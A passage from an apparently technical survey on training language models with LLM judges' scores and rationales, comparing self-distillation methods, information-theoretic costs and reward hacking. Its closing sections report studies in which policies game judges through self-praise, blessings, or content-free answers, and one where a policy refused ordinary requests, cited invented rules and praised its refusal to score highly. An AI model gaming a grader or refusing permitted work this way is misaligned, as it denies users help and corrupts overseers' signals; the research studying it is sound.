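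In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct evidence on open-ended tasks. They trained models on 7,500 real user requests, each with its own rubric. For the GRPO baseline, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10. In their own method, the judge turned its assessment into general advice for similar tasks, which the informed copy received. For example, when a travel guide called everything in Morocco "amazing", the judge advised using varied and specific descriptions. As in SDPO, the policy then learned to match the informed copy on its own responses.

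One set of runs varied what the informed copy received. Qwen3-1.7B was the policy and Qwen3-4B the judge. GPT-4o graded responses to held-out user requests, and IFEval measured how well the model followed precise instructions about format.

| Training | User requests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| GRPO on the judge's rating | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Judge's full rationale | 67.9 | 64.6 |
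| Rubric, without any assessment of the response | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| General advice based on the assessment | 68.6 | 68.8 |

The unedited rationale worked no better than the rating, and it made the model worse at following instructions. Ye and colleagues explain that a prompt full of evaluation makes the informed copy write more like a critic, and the policy imitates this. Rewriting the rationale as advice avoided the problem, but the advice led to a score only half a point higher than the rubric alone, so the judge's assessment of the particular response added little on this measure.

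The advantage over GRPO was clearer on some other benchmarks. With OLMo-3-7B as both policy and judge, the method had a win rate of 50.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 45.9% for GRPO, and scored 47.5 on WildBench, compared with 42.1. With Qwen3-8B as the policy and GPT-4o as the judge, GRPO did slightly better on AlpacaEval. GPT-4o wrote all the rubrics and graded all the benchmarks, although Ye and colleagues found the same trends with a stronger grader.

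*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) also found that training a model to match a copy of itself that had seen the feedback worked better than RL on subjective tasks, though the model being trained was itself a judge. The feedback named the criterion that decided each case, and the paper warns that the method may not help when feedback is generic or misses that criterion.

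The policy can also write the feedback itself. In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026), the policy receives its failed answer to a multiple-choice science question and the letter of the correct option, and must work out where it went wrong. In *SRPO*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) have the policy summarise the lessons of an attempt in two to five bullet points, which the informed copy reads before the prompt. They report 73.3% on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-8B, using about a quarter of GRPO's computation. In both methods, the only outside information is the outcome or the correct answer, so the feedback is limited to what the policy can infer from it.

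### Delayed consequences

Matching the informed copy token by token has a theoretical weakness. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, point out that SDPO corrects each token for the disagreement at that position only. But an early token also determines which positions the policy reaches later. If $D_t$ is the disagreement at position $t$, the full gradient of the expected total disagreement is

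$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta D_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \sum_{\tau > t} D_\tau\Big].$$

SDPO keeps the left term and drops the right one, which gives each token responsibility for the disagreement that follows it. (Grad2Reward, described earlier, does credit each token with later rewards.)

Suppose response B contains the words "according to a study called", followed by the invented title. Both copies may give those words a high probability, since a response with a real source could contain them too. Their probabilities differ only at the title. If the policy can't produce a real title, it can't fix the problem there, and it needs to learn not to start a citation that it can't finish. SDPO doesn't teach it this, because both copies give similar probabilities to the words that begin the citation.

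Agrawal and colleagues prove the point with a problem of two steps and three possible actions. The policy and the informed copy disagree only in the second step, on just one of the branches the first step can lead to. The left term gives the first step a gradient of zero, so the policy stays where it started, with an expected reward of 1/3. The full gradient changes the first step and raises the expected reward to 2/5. The example requires that the policy can't learn to match the informed copy on that branch. If it could, the left term alone would eventually remove the disagreement. Large language models are flexible, but they can't match a copy that has facts they lack, as with the missing title.

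They also show that moving towards a better-informed copy can temporarily make the policy worse. Suppose there are three possible responses, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The policy produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, for an average reward of 0.4. The informed copy's probabilities are 0.5, 0.01 and 0.49, for an average of 0.505. The two differ most on the middle response, which the informed copy almost never produces. A small natural-gradient step on SDPO's KL divergence mainly takes probability away from that response, and about two thirds of it goes to the worst one, so the average reward falls. In this simple case, the reward would recover if training continued until the policy matched the informed copy, but in real training the informed copy keeps changing.

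Their method, DistIL, includes the missing term and replaces SDPO's divergence with cross-entropy, which pulls the policy towards the informed copy's probabilities more directly. After five hours of training on four science subjects, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench v6, the corresponding scores were 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%. The objection is sound in theory, but SDPO still beat GRPO in these tests. Because DistIL changes two things at once, the results don't show how much of its gain comes from delayed credit.

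### Keeping the reward as well

GRPO doesn't have this problem, because it credits or blames every token for the final outcome, however late the mistake appears. But it doesn't identify which tokens were responsible, which is a reason to combine the two signals. Hübotter and colleagues tried a weighted average of the GRPO and SDPO advantages, with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO. It helped Qwen3-0.6B, whose informed copy was unreliable, but did slightly worse than SDPO alone with Qwen3-8B.

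Ding uses the informed copy only where GRPO learns nothing. His method, HDPO, runs GRPO as usual and looks for mathematics problems on which every attempt failed. The policy then solves these problems with the reference solution in its prompt. A checker discards any wrong solutions, and the policy learns to match the informed copy's token probabilities along the correct ones, this time without the reference. The loss is

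$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{JSD}},$$

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. Ding argues that the informed copy is easier to imitate than a separate teacher, because the two versions of the policy differ only in what they have read.

HDPO made some hard problems solvable within several attempts, but the gains were small. For a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts rose by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points, and in eight attempts by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same.

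Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*, add information from the informed copy to every response, but limit its influence. The copy rates each token twice, once with the correct answer in its prompt ($x^+$) and once with a wrong answer from the same group ($x^-$). The difference between the two ratings adjusts the GRPO advantage:

$$e_{i,t} = \log\frac{\pi_{\bar\theta}(y_{i,t} \mid x^+_i, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\bar\theta}(y_{i,t} \mid x^-_i, y_{i,<t})}, \qquad A_{i,t} = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r) + \kappa\,\operatorname{clip}(e_{i,t}, -\delta, \delta).$$

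Here $\bar\theta$ stands for the informed copy's weights. Any general effect of having an answer in the prompt should appear in both ratings and largely cancel out. Yue and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.2 and $\kappa$ to at most 0.5, so the adjustment never exceeds 0.1. If one response in a group of eight is correct, the other seven have a GRPO advantage of -0.125. After the adjustment, the advantages of their tokens range from -0.225 to -0.025. The reward still determines whether a response becomes more or less probable, while the informed copy determines which tokens change most. If all eight responses fail, the adjustment is the only signal. This happened in 20–30% of groups early in training and in about 10% at the end.

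On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 40.8% before training, 44.9% with SDPO, 57.3% with GRPO and 59.4% with SIPO. Yue and colleagues attribute SDPO's small gain to an informed copy that is overconfident and penalises long reasoning too heavily. A copy with the answer already in its prompt gains little from exploring or checking, but the policy has to do both. Hübotter and colleagues had reported as an advantage that SDPO's responses were less than a third as long as GRPO's. Shorter reasoning may be harmless on undergraduate science questions but lower accuracy on competition mathematics.

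SIPO's advantage was smaller outside mathematics. Across four science subjects and a tool-use task, it averaged 72.9% after five hours, compared with 72.0% for SDPO. The stronger version of GRPO in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments averaged 70.4% on the same tasks. Yue and colleagues' main table reports a much lower average for a version of GRPO that takes only one gradient step per batch.

Neither HDPO nor SIPO uses a judge's rationale. Both depend on reference answers or mechanical checks, which open-ended tasks lack. SIPO's version for programming is closer to what a judge could provide, because the informed copy is given a successful and a failed response instead of a correct and a wrong answer. With a judge, these could be responses H and B, perhaps with their rationales. The judge's score would then determine the direction of each update, so an error in the score could still reinforce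 a bad response even if the rationale correctly described its fault.

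## How much supervision the score discards, and what that costs in samples

Methods that train on rationales start from the complaint that a score throws away most of what the judge has found out. Information theory offers a way to measure the loss. Its unit, the bit, is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If score $s$ has probability $p_s$, a score carries on average

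$$H = -\sum_s p_s \log_2 p_s$$

bits, which is its entropy.

Among the eight bread responses, one scored 2, three scored 4, two scored 5, one scored 7 and one scored 9. If these shares are typical, the score has an entropy of about 2.16 bits per response, while an accept/reject verdict with a threshold of 7 has 0.81 bits. Picking out one of eight equally likely responses takes 3 bits, so the score is 0.84 bits short. The tie between B, C and D, which have different faults, accounts for 0.59 bits of that shortfall, and the tie between E and F accounts for the rest. Luo and colleagues give a similar example, in which a redundant but correct response and a compact one full of typos both get 0.8.

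The loss looks small here because no message about eight equally likely responses can carry more than 3 bits. Suppose instead that a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and that responses meet each criterion half the time, independently of the others. The ten verdicts then carry 10 bits, but their sum carries only 2.7 bits. Real criteria overlap, so the gap is probably smaller in practice.

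*STRIDE* (2026) states the general limit. Let $R$ be the reward and $Z$ the guidance that a perfect critic could give about the reasoning. The information that the reward provides about this guidance can't exceed the reward's own entropy:

$$I(R;Z) \le H(R).$$

A 0/1 reward provides at most one bit of guidance per response. It may provide much less, since random scores would have high entropy but give no guidance.

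### Noise in the score

Real judges are somewhere between perfect and random. As an illustration, assume that the quality of responses has a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale, and that the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 4.5 points. These figures are invented, not measured. If quality and errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the score carries

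$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{15^2}{4.5^2}\right) \approx 1.8 \text{ bits}$$

about quality. A 100-point scale seems to promise more than a ten-point one, but most of the additional precision is noise. With errors of 9 points, the score would carry just under 1 bit. Averaging four grades with independent 4.5-point errors would give about 2.8 bits, so the developer would pay for three more grades to gain one more bit, and that bit would still be about overall quality rather than about the fault.

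### Groups with identical scores

How much information a score carries also depends on how good the policy is. An accept/reject verdict carries a full bit only if half of the responses pass. When nearly all of them fail, another failure verdict adds little information. GRPO also learns only from score differences within a group, so it gets no signal from a group in which every response fails. The table assumes eight independent responses per prompt.

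| Success rate | Bits per verdict | Bits per group | Groups with identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.6 | 92% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.8 | 43% |
| 50% | 1 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 3.8 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.6 | 92% |

At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight responses contain no success. Every advantage in these groups is zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. The same share of groups is wasted at a success rate of 99%, but the policy then has little left to learn from that prompt.

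Ratings are less likely to tie than pass/fail verdicts. Eight responses can all miss a threshold of 7 and still have different scores, so GRPO can compute nonzero advantages for them. But if all eight are equally bad, their scores differ only because of the judge's errors, and the update moves the policy in a random direction.

Song and colleagues work out what rare successes cost in samples. Consider one component of the gradient, meaning the push on the weights in one particular direction. With a 0/1 reward and no baseline, failed responses contribute nothing to the estimate. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of responses succeed, and that the successes contribute $a$ on average, with a mean square of $b$. Over all responses, the average contribution is $\varepsilon a$ and the mean square is $\varepsilon b$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

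$$\frac{\varepsilon |a|}{\sqrt{\varepsilon b}} = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\frac{|a|}{\sqrt{b}} \le \sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. The number of responses needed for a reliable estimate grows with the inverse square of this ratio, so it is at least of the order of $1/\varepsilon$. That means about 100 responses at a success rate of 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%, just to learn whether a weight should go up or down.

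A simpler argument gives the same order of magnitude. The estimate stays at zero until the first success. At a success rate of 1%, 69 responses give an even chance of at least one success, and 299 give a 95% chance. Song and colleagues used 32 groups of eight responses, or 256 in total, for each training step, so a 1% success rate would produce two or three successes per step. On Binary Matrix, where the untrained policy solved about 0.1% of the problems, there would be roughly one success every four steps. A judge can write a rationale for each failed response as well.

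The result describes the start of training, when the responses still come from the initial policy. If training doubles the success rate, the number of responses needed falls by half. Training on scores therefore takes the most samples on tasks the policy can hardly do. The case for using rationales to save samples is much weaker on tasks it often gets right.

### Bits that matter and bits that don't

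By this measure, text carries far more information than a score. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model in pre-training gains about 3 bits from each token for most of the run. At that rate, a 300-token answer about bread would carry about 900 bits, over 400 times the entropy of its score. The gap widens as responses get longer. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that the policy may write hundreds of thousands of tokens before it receives its single reward.

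Yet RL works, and one explanation is that most of the bits in a text have nothing to do with the task. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) argues that SFT forces a model to absorb many of these irrelevant bits. A worked solution contains a method, but also its writer's wording and layout, and SFT treats them all alike because nothing marks which parts matter. In RL, the policy's own responses vary in just as many irrelevant ways, but only the features that lead to success correlate with reward. Their effects add up over many samples, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. With $k$ responses to a prompt, the reward carries at most $k \cdot H(R)$ bits, but all of them concern the task.

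If this is right, a model should need less room to store what it learns from RL. Morris and colleagues tested this with a method called TinyLoRA, which changes a weight matrix $W$ through a handful of trainable numbers $v_i$:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the few most important directions of $W$, and the $P_i$ are random matrices. All of these stay fixed during training, and many layers can share the same $v_i$, so the number of trained parameters can be as low as one for the whole model.

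One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school math problems, and compared two methods. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, used an automatic check of the answer as the reward, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used worked solutions. Before this training, the model solved 76% of the test problems. With 13 trainable parameters, GRPO raised this to 91% and SFT to 83%. With 120, GRPO reached 95% and SFT 84%. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match GRPO's performance.

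The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Three passes over the data with four attempts per problem produce 90,000 verdicts, or up to 90,000 bits of reward. The reward therefore provided far more bits than the update could hold, so a shortage of bits did not limit the policy, at least on this task.

The size of the gain is less certain. Another table in the paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure from earlier work, and a model with 13 trained parameters at 91.8%. Some of the 15-point improvement may therefore come from how the untrained model was prompted or how its answers were read. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Training 196 parameters gave 87% of the improvement from full training, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

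Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. That would explain why training so few parameters was enough, but it also means the result may not hold for tasks that require new knowledge. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems. All the tasks were mathematical. The SFT solutions also came from a source other than the model being trained, and Morris and colleagues note that training on the model's own outputs might work differently, so the experiment provides little evidence about filtered fine-tuning.

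A model may need many samples to learn something that takes little space to store. A combination lock opens with a few digits, but someone told only that each attempt is wrong may need thousands of attempts to find them. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA, which trains very few numbers, to compress what a policy has learned and prove limits on how badly the policy can do on new problems. But Bridgewater (2026), describing the training pipeline, reports that RL with so few trainable numbers often gives poor results because the reward is sparse. The pipeline therefore trains a full-sized teacher with RL first. The small student then learns from the teacher's ratings of each token in the student's own responses, a denser signal that worked better for finding the few numbers that hold the skill.

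Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, try to measure which bits of a target text concern the task. They compute each token's probability under the untrained model twice, once with the prompt ($p_{\text{with}}$) and once without it ($p_{\text{without}}$), and keep the preceding text the same. The prompt's contribution in bits is

$$\log_2 \frac{p_{\text{with}}}{p_{\text{without}}}.$$

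If the prompt raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.8, it removes 3 of the token's 3.3 bits of surprise. If the probability is 0.5 with or without the prompt, it removes none. SFT that gives more weight to tokens for which the prompt removes a large share of the surprise did better than ordinary SFT in mathematics and programming. This supports the idea that much of a target text is irrelevant to the task.

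But a bit can be relevant to the task and still be harmful. The invented article in bread response B presumably has a title about stale bread. Such a title is far more likely after a question about stale bread than without it, so the method would give it a high weight. A judge is still needed to decide whether the information is correct.

A rationale has the same mix of useful and useless bits. In *SRPO*, the policy writes its own notes on an attempt, and an informed copy of the policy reads them. Liu and colleagues varied the notes and measured accuracy on AIME 2024.

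| What the informed copy reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% |
| Random text of the same length as the notes | 66.5% |
| Only the outcome of the attempt | 67.2% |
| More than ten bullet points | 70.0% |
| Two to five bullet points | 73.3% |

Random text has many bits but no useful ones, and it did about as well as no text. Longer notes did worse than short ones. The exact differences are somewhat uncertain because AIME 2024 is a small test and the paper gives two accuracies (45.0% and 60.0%) for what seems to be the same SFT model. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, short notes also did best, with a success rate of 64.7%, compared with 60.3% for long notes and 56.8% for the outcome alone.

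### Replacing the rationale with "correct" or "incorrect"

Song and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the content of a judge's rationale matters. They replaced each critique with a single sentence stating that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. The policy still made a second attempt, and both attempts still received rewards. They compared learning curves with and without this replacement for weighted revisions and for GRPO with two attempts, on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics.

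The full critiques generally led to higher accuracy on both the first and second attempts. The exception was first-attempt accuracy on Knights and Knaves under GRPO, where the choice of feedback made little difference because GRPO doesn't train the policy to give the revised answer on its first attempt. Useful information in a rationale is wasted if the training method doesn't improve the policy in the setting where it will be used.

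The test rules out the possibility that the gains came only from having a second try, but it doesn't show which part of the critique helped. Some critiques contained the answer, which a verdict alone never does. The verdict may also have carried almost no information in this setup, because the policy normally got a second attempt only after a failure and the verdict would nearly always have been "incorrect". A stricter test would keep the description of the fault and remove any part of the solution. Song and colleagues didn't repeat the test for rationale prediction, so we don't know how much detail that method needs.

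### What each method costs

Even a rationale with a lot of useful information may not be worth the resources needed to train on it. The table lists what each method needs for one prompt with eight first attempts, assuming that one judge call can return both a score and a rationale.

| Method | Policy responses | Judge calls | Text used from the judge | Additional passes through the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
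| GRPO on ratings | 8 | 8 | Score | None |
| GRPO on pairwise comparisons | 8 | 28 per criterion | Preference | None |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 8 | 8 | Verdict | None, and training covers only accepted responses |
| Conditioning on the rationale | 8 | 8 | Rationale | None, but the prompts are longer |
| Rationale prediction with RL | 8, plus up to 8 revisions | 8, plus up to 8 for revisions | Score and rationale | Training on each rationale |
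| Weighted revisions | 8, plus up to 8 revisions | 8, plus up to 8 for revisions | Score and rationale | Training on each revision without the rationale |
| Matching an informed copy | 8 | 8 | Rationale | One reading of each response by the copy |

A KL penalty adds a forward pass of the reference model over each response. A mechanical check can replace the judge's scores but usually not its rationales.

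The entries in different columns take different amounts of hardware time. Writing a long text takes much more than reading one because, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes, the hardware spends its time moving data through memory. A revision therefore adds a lot of hardware time, while a second reading of an existing response adds little. The methods with revisions can use twice as many policy responses per prompt as ordinary GRPO.

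The judge's text can also take a lot of compute to generate. In Song and colleagues' experiments, eight responses can require 1,600 words of critiques, plus eight step-by-step analyses with no word limit, all from a model much larger than the policy. The extra compute is small, though, if the judge would have written a rationale anyway.

"Sample-efficient" can refer to any of these quantities, and a method may reduce one while increasing another. SDPO reduced policy samples, matching GRPO's accuracy with a quarter as many generated responses. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) counts preference labels instead. Its method updates a reward model as new labels arrive and uses the model's uncertainty to guide exploration. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched ordinary offline training on 200,000, a tenfold reduction in labels but not necessarily in responses.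 The paper's figure of a thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation. Training the judge on an expert's rationales can likewise reduce the number of expert judgements needed, regardless of how many responses the policy then generates.

Samples can also be counted in prompts. With only 20 training prompts, Feedback Descent, which rewrites the model's prompt instead of updating its weights, improved the model's stories on LitBench and came close to rationale prediction. But on Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, accuracy after 200 training problems was 5.5%, about the same as before.

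Computation is the broadest measure, but the result depends on what the developer counts. Early drafts of *SRPO* reported about ten times less computation than GRPO. That figure covered only the second stage of the method, in which the policy learns to match the informed copy. The final version also counts the first attempts, the notes and a trial run with the notes in the prompt. The total is $5.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, 3.8 times less than GRPO's $20.8 \times 10^{18}$. Without the trial run, which training doesn't use, it would be almost 5 times less. Liu and colleagues report about 7.5 times less GPU time, partly because the first stage is easy to run in parallel.

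In *SRPO*, the policy writes its own notes, so there is no separate judge to pay for. With an external judge, a method that needs a quarter as many responses as GRPO is cheaper only if each response, including its judgement and any revision, costs less than four times as much as a GRPO response. A large judge that writes long critiques for a small policy could easily push the cost past that limit.

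## How reinforcement learning exploits a judge's errors

Training on more samples can make the policy worse if the judge makes errors that the policy can exploit. Early in training, a high score usually indicates a good response. But as Wang, Tian and colleagues explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimization pushes the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the judge's training data. On such text, superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate the score.

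Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ into three parts:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon.$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ is random noise. In these terms, reward hacking means that the average bias rises during training while the average true quality stalls or falls.

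Suppose a judge adds 0.5 points when a response praises itself, and that the praise lowers true quality by 0.25 points. The net gain is 0.25 points. In an idealised version of the policy gradient, each update multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{\eta J}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the responses are otherwise alike, the odds that a response praises itself after $T$ updates are

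$$\text{odds}_T = \text{odds}_0 \cdot e^{0.25\,\eta T}.$$

If $\eta = 0.2$ and 1% of responses contain self-praise at the start, 11% contain it after 50 updates, 60% after 100 and 95% after 150. By then the average score has risen by almost a quarter of a point, and the average true quality has fallen by the same amount.

Over 100 updates, the effect of a constant bias in the judge's scores grows 100-fold, but the typical sum of independent errors grows only 10-fold. If the judge gives a bonus for self-praise, that bonus cancels out of the advantages once every response in a group praises itself. The habit still doesn't fade, because any response without it scores below average.

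### Measuring over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed reward model in place of human annotators and trained other reward models on its preferences. The fixed model's own score, which the policy never trained on, served as the gold score, a more trusted evaluation for checking the training score. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, the gold score rose and then fell. Training past that peak, while the training score still rises, is called over-optimization.

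With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for RL is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ depend on the size of the reward model and of its training set. The peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$, and the gold score is back at its starting value when $d$ is $e$ times as large, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

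### Adding a known bias to a judge

A real judge has many biases at once, and true quality is hard to observe. Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training environment that adds one known bias to a judge. A copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores each response against a rubric, which gives the clean score. A second copy checks only for a chosen feature, and a response that has it earns an extra 0.5. The features were specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks from the VerInstruct dataset and on HealthBench, with one bias per run.

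Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The onset in the table is the step at which the gap between the biased and clean scores had passed a threshold and the feature had also become common among high-scoring responses.

| Training tasks | Bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
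| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |

The policy trained on HealthBench with the self-praise bias scored 36.1 on that benchmark, down from 42.8 before training. Training without an added bias raised the score to 47.4. The biases towards specific words and towards blessings did less harm, with scores of 44.4 and 43.2 respectively.

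Some of the damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model as its judge. After training on VerInstruct, the self-praising policy scored 10.5, while the policy without an added bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge has similar preferences.

The odds ratio in the table helps explain why the onsets differ. It covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and divides the odds of the feature among successful responses by its odds among unsuccessful ones. For example, if 20% of good medical answers and 10% of bad ones end with a blessing, the ratio is 0.25/0.111, or 2.25. Training that rewards good answers also makes blessings more common, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. Self-praise had a ratio of only about 0.5, so the reward for quality worked against it at first, and it needed more than 450 steps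 to take hold.

There were only six runs, and the run with the highest ratio did not have the earliest onset. The ratio also does not account for how often the policy writes the feature. Wang and colleagues think the rarity of the features may be why two of the biases never took hold.

Once hacking starts, how fast it spreads depends on how easily the policy can produce the feature. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format. When prompted for it, the untrained policy got the format right only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus made hacking start sooner but had little effect on how fast the format spread.

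### Predicting which flaw the policy will exploit

Developers of real judges don't know in advance which bias will matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this before RL begins. Their judges check answers to mathematics problems against a reference answer. Some of these judges accept certain responses that contain no mathematics, and the experiments cover 14 patterns of such responses. A pattern's false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it.

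A high false-positive rate does no harm if the policy never writes the pattern, because GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's exposure as

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot \text{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is the share of them that follow the pattern and FPR is the false-positive rate. This is the number of rewards that the pattern can expect to earn per step at the start of training. Their runs had 256 responses per step, from 32 prompts with eight responses each. The table shows three invented patterns at that size.

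| Pattern | Share of responses | False-positive rate | Exposure | Steps to earn 400 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6% | 5% | 0.77 | 521 |
| Q | 4% | 30% | 3.07 | 130 |
| R | 0.5% | 90% | 1.15 | 347 |

The policy should exploit pattern Q first, even though it writes P more often and the judge accepts R more reliably. In the experiments, patterns took hold after earning between 234 and 804 rewards. The last column overstates how long a pattern needs to take hold, because each reward makes the pattern a little more frequent, but the order of the patterns usually stays the same.

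The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and the policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs, and in 5 it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency. The policy did not exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92. In six more runs, Lyu and colleagues chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and recorded the predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

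A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, and the model it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate. On hard prompts, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one. Newer and larger judges can also have this problem. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted one of the patterns on 85% of problems, though the newer Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5%.

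Exposure predicts only what happens first. In several runs, another pattern later replaced the original one. Once most responses in a group follow the first pattern, the group's average acceptance rate approaches the rate for that pattern, so only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can score above average.

### Why hard prompts matter

The policy exploited the judge only on hard prompts, those it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. On easy prompts, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never became common.

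GRPO's advantages explain most of this. With accept/reject verdicts and groups of eight, an accepted response has the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}},$$

where $q$ is the share of the group that the judge accepts. (The factor 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation.) If the judge accepts only one response, its advantage is 2.47. If it accepts six, each gets 0.54. An empty answer that fools the judge on a hard problem may be the only success in its group, so training reinforces it strongly. In the experiments, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard prompts that it had on easy ones.

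Training also penalizes a pattern each time the judge rejects it, so the pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's responses in general. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 30% of responses that use a certain pattern. The pattern would spread on hard prompts where the judge accepts 20% of all responses, but training would suppress it on easy prompts where the judge accepts 65%, because an honest attempt would do better there.

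These results come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters. The original model wrote any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, far too rarely for RL to find them within 300 steps, so Lyu and colleagues inserted the patterns into a fine-tuning stage before RL. The patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the runs with pairs. The experiments therefore show which known pattern comes to dominate once the policy already writes several, but not how a policy starts writing them. A larger policy might also find flaws that nobody has listed. The hard and easy prompts came partly from different sources as well.

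### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons before it gives a score should be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b's scores, from 0 to 9, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce them. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. After training, the two kinds agreed with the gold scores about equally well. The researchers then used the judges' scores as rewards to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

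Training with judges that didn't reason led to ordinary over-optimization. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores peaked and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

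That apparent success was also reward hacking. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B. In every one, the policy refused an ordinary request, cited an invented rule against it and then praised its own refusal. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave a 9 to a refusal to write a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success. Rewriting the judge's prompt to warn against this trick didn't help.

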